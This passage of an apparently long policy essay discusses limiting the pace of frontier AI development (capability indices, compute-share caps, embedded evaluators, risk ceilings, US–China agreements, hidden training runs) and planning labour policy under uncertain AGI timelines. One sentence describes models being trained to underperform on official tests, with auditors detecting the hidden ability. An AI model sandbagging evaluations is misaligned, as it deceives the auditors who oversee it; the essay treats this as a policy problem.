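| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss, roughly a year's progress at the index's earlier rate. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3.

A policy could directly limit how many points AI models gain each year on a capability index. However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A limit of 15 points a year might then be strict in one part of the scale and loose in another. Companies could also train their models to do badly on the official tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability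 appears.

Other measures cover how a company works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI seems closest to what a limit on self-improvement should control. But AI might do 90% of the tasks in a laboratory whose progress depends on the other 10%, so a high share does not prove fast progress.

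A rule on how companies divide their computing power would be easier to write. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by a factor of about 4.3. Under Cotra's simple formula, which gives labour and experiments equal weight, algorithms would then improve about half as fast. If AI did all the research on the same chips, labour would shrink too, and the rate of improvement would fall to less than a quarter of what it was before the cap.

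Such a cap depends on what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because they expect companies to relabel whatever they can to avoid the cap.

### Who checks, and what happens at a breach

Embedded evaluators are the most developed proposal for checking on AI companies. Amodei models them on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators and plans to admit several organisations. METR's assessment shows both the value and the weakness of this arrangement, since METR saw far more than an outsider could but had to leave most of its best evidence unpublished. A regulator would need the right to see that evidence even if the public could not.

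Lifland and colleagues describe four designs for American rules:

| Design | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their chips to serve customers | Suitable only as a stopgap |
| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies publish | Gains most of its extra time at lower capability levels, where time is less valuable |
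| Older models only | AI used in research must have finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| A ceiling on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | Relies on assessors' judgement, which companies and governments can try to influence |

They consider the risk ceiling the best design if a government can run it well, because it rewards a company for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. In their example, if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

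A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face only criticism, and it can withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitments to pause. Under Amodei's legislation, the government could block a dangerous model through a defined administrative process. In the design with fixed shares of computing power, the government could also reduce the share for capabilities research whenever AI improved too quickly.

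It is unclear whether the US government could now require AI companies to slow down. Lifland and colleagues believe it could do so with almost no preparation, though some measures might need Congress. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog replies that no existing statute mentions training runs or computing shares, and that nobody has used the available emergency powers to pace a technology. New legislation would be safer but take longer.

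### National rules or an international agreement

The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which countries slow AI down together. It uses many of the same mechanisms as *How to pace the US frontier*, but in a different order.

| | *How to pace the US frontier* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| First step | American rules, then a wider agreement if possible | An international agreement before serious national regulation |
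| Who must agree | The US government | At least the United States and China |
| Time it could gain | About a year, if China does not slow down too | Years, possibly decades |
| What companies publish | Safety research | All AI research |
| If rivals race ahead | The United States can speed up again | "Mutually assured compute destruction" discourages them |

National rules are easier to start, and officials could learn from them, but they may not slow development for long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei would rather keep the lead and slow down only as much as it allows. The two therefore disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe.

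### China and open-weight models

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by four to eight months. They think China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. Poor security also weakens the case for racing, because building a superhuman system sooner gains the United States little if China can steal it soon afterward.

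In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, those chips can do the work of extra researchers, so the United States could speed up quickly if it had to. Parrack acknowledges that this advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. The argument supports a delay of a few months, such as a 90-day waiting period, but not one of several years.

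Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds a larger gap in hacking ability. If American companies could do research only with AI at least nine months old, their foreign rivals might be using better models that were free to download.

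Slowing frontier developers should also slow open-weight developers, to the extent that they copy frontier work. A person who downloads a model also lacks the chips to run thousands of copies of it as researchers. A speed limit could therefore restrain large-scale self-improvement while doing little to stop a criminal who has one capable model. Defences against such criminals would have to be ready within months of each advance at the frontier.

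### Secret training and competition law

In June, Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country or company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Runs become easier to hide as algorithms improve, because they need less computation. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 might manage in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips running for three months. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 chips for the same period, and these would fit in a much smaller building.

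backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees this as a serious problem for *AI 2040*. That plan makes algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors can watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and that the strongest may well have used more than 10²⁶. Even so, any agreement that relies on watching only the largest clusters will weaken with time.

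IFP wants companies and the US government to build a fully verifiable data centre and test monitoring equipment before anyone needs it. Controlling chip supply could also help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only countries with certified AI regulation to import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to accept inspection.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal even if their motives are good, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Pachocki's proposal may avoid part of the problem because each company would adopt the limits individually. A law imposing the same limit on everyone would avoid most of it.

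### What happens when a limit ends

If companies keep buying chips while a limit is in force, they can use them all for research once it ends. In Larsen and Dean's example, lifting the 15% cap would let a company immediately more than quadruple its research computing, not counting chips bought during the limit. AI could then improve faster than it would have without the limit. Lifland and colleagues think this danger is greatest after a long international agreement, which is why *AI 2040* includes a threat to destroy chips. For a national limit of about a year, a government could instead raise the cap in steps. This works only if the limit ends as planned, rather than because the government panics about a rival.

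### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A speed limit could protect a leading company by making it harder for others to catch up, and strict reporting rules cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if its leaders are sincere.

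Some of Anthropic's proposals would burden it more than its competitors. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower compute threshold may bring more of its models under regulation. Amodei's legislation would also leave the company open to lawsuits and stricter state laws. But Anthropic has so far set its own waiting period and the terms of evaluators' access, and it can change both. These limits would deserve more trust if a public agency set the length of the waiting period and evaluators did not need the company's permission to stay.

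## Planning for labour and social effects when the date is uncertain

The American limits on AI development proposed so far would gain about a year at most if China did not also slow down. Replacing a benefit system or building a training scheme can take longer than that. Governments therefore have to decide what to start while serious forecasts of AGI still range from one year to several decades.

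### When to start

Suppose a measure against mass job loss takes two years to set up, costs $1 billion, and prevents $10 billion in losses if it is ready in time. If the choice is between starting now and never starting, then starting is worthwhile when the chance of needing the measure once it is ready is above 10%, because at 10% the expected savings equal the cost. A government can therefore have good reason to start even if it thinks mass job loss is unlikely.

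If the labour shock comes within two years, a measure that takes longer than that to introduce will be late even if the government starts now. By itself, a forecast of early AGI therefore supports only measures that can take effect quickly. Job losses will probably come later than the AI that causes them, which gives labour policy more time than the AI forecasts suggest.

A government can usually wait a year and see what happens. Waiting leaves people unprotected in the third year, which only an immediate start would cover. But it saves the money if the year's news shows that nobody needs the measure. With reliable news, starting now is better than waiting when

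10 × (chance of a shock in the third year) > 1 × (chance that the news would lead the government to drop the measure)

The table compares two invented forecasts of a labour shock. The fast one uses the numbers from forecast A at the start, with a 14% chance of a shock in the third year and 32% in the seven years after that. The slow one gives 2% and 25% for the same periods. The table leaves out shocks more than ten years away, because there would be time to prepare for them later. Each figure in the table is the expected loss prevented, minus the cost.

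| Choice | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and finish | 3.60 | 1.70 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then start | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| Wait a year, learn exactly when the shock will come, then decide | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| Spend 0.2 on the first year's work now, learn the same, then decide | 4.03 | 2.28 |

Under the fast forecast, starting now is better than waiting a year, even if waiting would bring perfect information, while under the slow forecast, waiting is better only if the year reveals a lot. The best choice under either forecast is to do the cheap early work now, such as drafting the law and designing the payment system, and decide in a year whether to pay for the rest.

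### What a year of waiting would reveal

Economic data may show very little by the end of 2027. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths for the American economy. All three start in mid-2026, when AI can affect 14% of workers' tasks and people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. By 2030 that share grows to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and in how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation.

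| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in office and professional employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Office and professional wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
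| Workers' share of national income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial one.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. If a government waits until it can tell them apart in the data, and then starts work on a measure that takes two years to prepare, the measure will be ready in 2030 or later. Tests of AI's abilities should give earlier warning, so they are a better guide to when to start preparing, while employment data are more useful for deciding when to start paying people.

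The extreme scenario may still understate the harm to workers. It leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their incomes, which would put other people out of work. The model assumes that displaced workers who change occupation earn the full wage in their new one immediately. It also leaves out robots, which could undo the rise in other wages. AI advances more slowly in the scenario than in the forecasts with the shortest timelines, doing only about half of today's office and professional work by 2030.

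### Measures and how long they take

The lead times in this table are rough guesses, because most of them depend on how quickly a legislature acts.

| Measure | Lead time | If AI can do most office work |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Months, or years if the payment system needs replacing | Help until they run out |
| Short-time work and credits for keeping staff | About a year for a new scheme | Fail, because the old work does not return |
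| Wage insurance | About a year | Fails for people who cannot find another job |
| Training for a particular sector | One to three years | Works only for jobs AI cannot do |
| Cash payments | Months with a working payment system, otherwise years | Work if the government has the revenue |
| Taxes that do not depend on wages | Two years or more | Work, and matter more |
| Investment accounts for citizens | Decades | Help people who have had one for long enough |

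Unemployment insurance is the quickest measure to use because it already exists. But Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) points out that many American states run it on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims in the pandemic. States took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Replacing those systems is slow, but the work could begin now and would help in any recession.

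Good evidence supports paying unemployment benefits for longer in a slump. Extended benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and they helped families keep up essential spending. Spending drops sharply when benefits run out. Since 1970, a federal programme has extended benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly. Anthropic therefore suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

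Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when somebody takes a worse-paid job. If a clerk who earned $60,000 finds work at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests that this gets more people back to work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so the American result may not hold in another country or for a much larger scheme.

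Under short-time work, employers cut hours instead of jobs and the government makes up part of the lost pay. These schemes preserve jobs during a temporary shock but can prop up unproductive companies. Anthropic proposes a related tax credit for companies that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different roles. A company could claim the credit for people it would have kept anyway, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of fraud.

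Government retraining programmes have a mixed record. Short courses that prepare people for particular employers or sectors have done better, raising participants' incomes significantly. These courses work because the employers are hiring. They would be less successful if a million people took the same course and applied for the same vacancies.

Anthropic lists universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, only as an idea for research. Trials of cash payments can measure how recipients spend the money and whether they work less. But a trial with a few thousand people in an ordinary labour market cannot show what would happen to wages, prices and taxes if the whole country received the money while jobs were disappearing.

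### General support or support for victims of AI

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving general programmes, because nobody knows which workers AI will affect. If a government had subsidised training for radiologists, they might not have needed it. General programmes also don't require proof of why a job disappeared, which economists with millions of payroll records still dispute. The United States nonetheless has a long history of tying aid to the cause of job loss. Equitable Growth (2026) reviews the longest-running example, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

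Relying on existing programmes would leave people out. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that millions of workers whom AI may affect would get no benefits under present rules. People who have never had a job generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, yet the clearest sign of AI's effect in current employment data is that employers are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. A plan built on unemployment insurance alone would therefore miss many of the first people affected.

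Assistance may work better if it is targeted by need rather than by the cause of job loss. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, find that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million American workers most exposed to AI are in jobs where people generally have a high capacity to manage a job change. They single out another 6.1 million as a particular concern. Helping only that smaller group would cost less and could start sooner. But a person's ability to find another job also depends on how many others are looking, so the 26.5 million would be less safe if they all had to change jobs at once.

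### If AI can do most office work

Training, job matching and wage insurance help people move to another job. Anthropic accepts that they may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. Even in the extreme scenario, where other occupations are hiring and paying much more, changing occupation is hard. Currently, only 19% of unemployed Americans from office and professional occupations who find work take a job outside those occupations. For managers and professionals the figure is 10%. Licensing rules add to the difficulty, since about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate. Anthropic proposes federal funding for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter, for example by shortening the path to qualification.

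Anthropic also warns that some measures designed for a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one. For example, a credit for keeping staff ties people's income more closely to having a job when society may need to loosen that link. It is hard to tell in time which kind of shock is under way. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay about forecasting AI, points out that there is no clear way to distinguish people who are "permanently unemployable" from those who are merely unemployed.

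Income support that lasts for years requires revenue that doesn't shrink with wages. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. Without AI, every 100 units of national income include 60 from work and 40 from capital, which yield 24 units of tax. In the extreme scenario, work brings in 60.3 units and capital 72.6, which yield 29 units of tax. Paying each additional unemployed person 60% of the average wage would cost about 3.3 units, less than the 5 units of extra revenue.

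A government that taxed only wages would collect about 0.1 units more than before and could not afford those payments. How urgently a country needs new taxes therefore depends on how much it already collects from capital. Anthropic's candidates for new taxes include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark as saying, "Policymakers should get ready to spend." That advice is reasonable if growth reaches 15%, but AI could also put people out of work without making the economy grow that fast.

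### Company and government plans, and their triggers

Anthropic's framework has three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger.

| Trigger | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% unemployment, with much job-changing | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, credits for keeping staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits, rules on how fast companies displace workers |
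| Above historical peaks | Income support that lasts for years, new taxes, perhaps a universal basic income |

Anthropic's own scenarios show a weakness in this trigger. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is only 4.6% in 2030, although workers' share of income has fallen almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9%, which is below the April 2020 peak of nearly 15% and so would not activate the third tier. The company also recommends watching wages, workers' share of income and the number of people in work, but sets no thresholds for them.

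A trigger is also dangerous if preparation waits for it. Suppose unemployment rises steadily from 4% to 12% over two years, and a measure takes two years to prepare. If preparation starts when unemployment passes 10%, after 18 months, the measure is ready three and a half years after the rise began. If preparation starts at 5%, the measure is ready after two years and three months. It would be better still to start preparing before unemployment rises at all and use the 10% trigger only to begin payments.

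Of Anthropic's proposals, investment accounts would take the longest to work. The federal government already puts money into accounts for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, possibly with shares in AI companies. At an assumed return of 7% a year, $5,000 grows to about $5,700 in two years and $19,300 in twenty. The company acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future.

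Anthropic has also promised $200 million for research, which will pay for trials and evaluations of promising policies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). TechNews' *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦？* (2026) puts the company's total commitment at $350 million. Trials take time, so their results may come too late to help with an early shock unless the fund first tests measures that governments could introduce soon.

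Even within Anthropic, people disagree about the urgency. Its economist Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the scenarios, points out that the disruption has not yet shown up in the data. Amodei has said it is coming fast and might justify a response as large as universal basic income, according to Fortune (2026).

Elsewhere, many plans are still at an early stage. Huamani reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders discussed a public wealth fund that would give the public part ownership of the AI companies. President Trump said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public. According to Brookings, the economic effects of AI were barely on the American policy agenda until 2026. Brookings has since published Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a proposal with cost estimates.

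In September, a group of state legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged AI companies to set up their own framework immediately, saying that AI would probably advance faster than government could respond (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Companies can act sooner than legislatures, but they cannot extend unemployment benefits or raise taxes.

### Young people and public services

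A student who begins a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031, by which time Anthropic's scenarios differ widely. In the extreme scenario, office wages are lower than they would have been without AI, and other wages are a third higher. That seems to favour practical training, but the advantage could disappear if robots improve quickly. A student who chooses a shorter qualification, or one that leads to several occupations, depends less on either forecast being right.

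Anthropic proposes monthly payments for people who cannot find a first job after a documented search, with more for those who take work in understaffed services such as healthcare, education, childcare and elder care. It also wants employers to redesign junior jobs around AI. Hiring more teachers and carers would be useful even if AI never caused mass unemployment, so it is a fairly safe investment on any forecast. Hiring would still take years for jobs that require qualifications.

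### Planning for a one-year timeline

People who fear that AI will kill or disempower humanity face a tighter version of the same problem. A dangerous system could do harm as soon as it exists, without waiting for employers to adopt it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues as follows:

1. Without a slowdown, superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028.
2. The leading company may not have learned to control it by then.
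3. In many such cases, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe.
4. So most people working on these risks should choose projects that can take effect within that time.

Jurkovic recommends that people without technical skills try to persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for government, or lobby California for a law or executive order. Lobbying the federal government would become promising after an incident about ten times as severe as July's attack on Hugging Face. Outside researchers could measure how much AI research is automated and how companies use their computing power, since any pause would need these measurements. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers.

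Mowshowitz agrees that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also thinks it is bad to assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between the writers Tsvi and Abram, Tsvi argues that people trying to reduce these risks already put too much effort into plans for AGI within ten years, at the expense of plans for a later arrival.

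Jurkovic's changing forecasts show the danger of relying on one date. The original version of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put the median for AGI in 2027. Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029 in February 2026, then back to around the end of 2027 that November. Anyone who chose projects to fit each forecast would have changed direction twice in nine months.

Dean Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, estimates about a 20% chance that AI that outperforms top experts will arrive by the end of 2027. If short projects help only if it arrives by then, and long projects help only if it doesn't, a short project has to be four times as effective as a long one, when each helps, to be equally valuable overall. At a 35% chance it has to be about twice as effective, and at 2% about 49 times as effective.

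This calculation understates Jurkovic's case, because a successful slowdown would also give the long projects more time. Jurkovic can also argue that few non-technical people do short-term work, so the next person to join may achieve more there than on a long project. That argument weakens as more people switch, so it supports moving a lot of effort to short-term work for now, while keeping enough people on projects that would be slow to rebuild.

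A review date can stop a temporary emergency from becoming permanent. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, June 2025) proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation feels much the same in 2028. People who move to short-term work could agree now on which results would make them move back.

### What extra time is for

Slowing AI gives a government the same advantage as starting earlier. On the fast forecast, there is a 46% chance that the shock comes in years three to ten, after a measure that takes two years to prepare and starts today would be ready. If a slowdown delayed every shock by a year, the measure would also be ready for those that would have come in the second year, which raises the chance of being ready in time to 66%. A two-month slowdown raises it to only about 49%. If the government responds to the one-year slowdown by starting a year later, the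 chance falls back to 46%.

A slowdown could replace most preparation only if it lasted long enough for people to retire or change jobs as they normally would, as in the earlier example of an occupation that halves over 20 years. No American proposal would last nearly that long. Limits on developing new models would also leave companies free to find more uses for their existing ones. Anthropic expects its framework to be relevant even to AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year.

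Governments could slow displacement directly. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support rules and incentives that limit how quickly companies displace workers, provided these apply to every company. A company that held back alone would lose business to its competitors. Such rules would protect people while governments prepared other measures, but they would have to end or change if the old jobs were never coming back.

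It is easy to check whether a government has used a slowdown in AI development to prepare some measures. A state can test its benefit system with as many claims as it received at the height of the pandemic and see how long people would wait for their money. A legislature can pass automatic benefit extensions before anybody needs them, and a tax office can practise collecting a small levy on AI use before it depends on a large one. If the benefit system still fails its test after a year's slowdown, people who lose their jobs will wait as long for their money as they would have without the slowdown.
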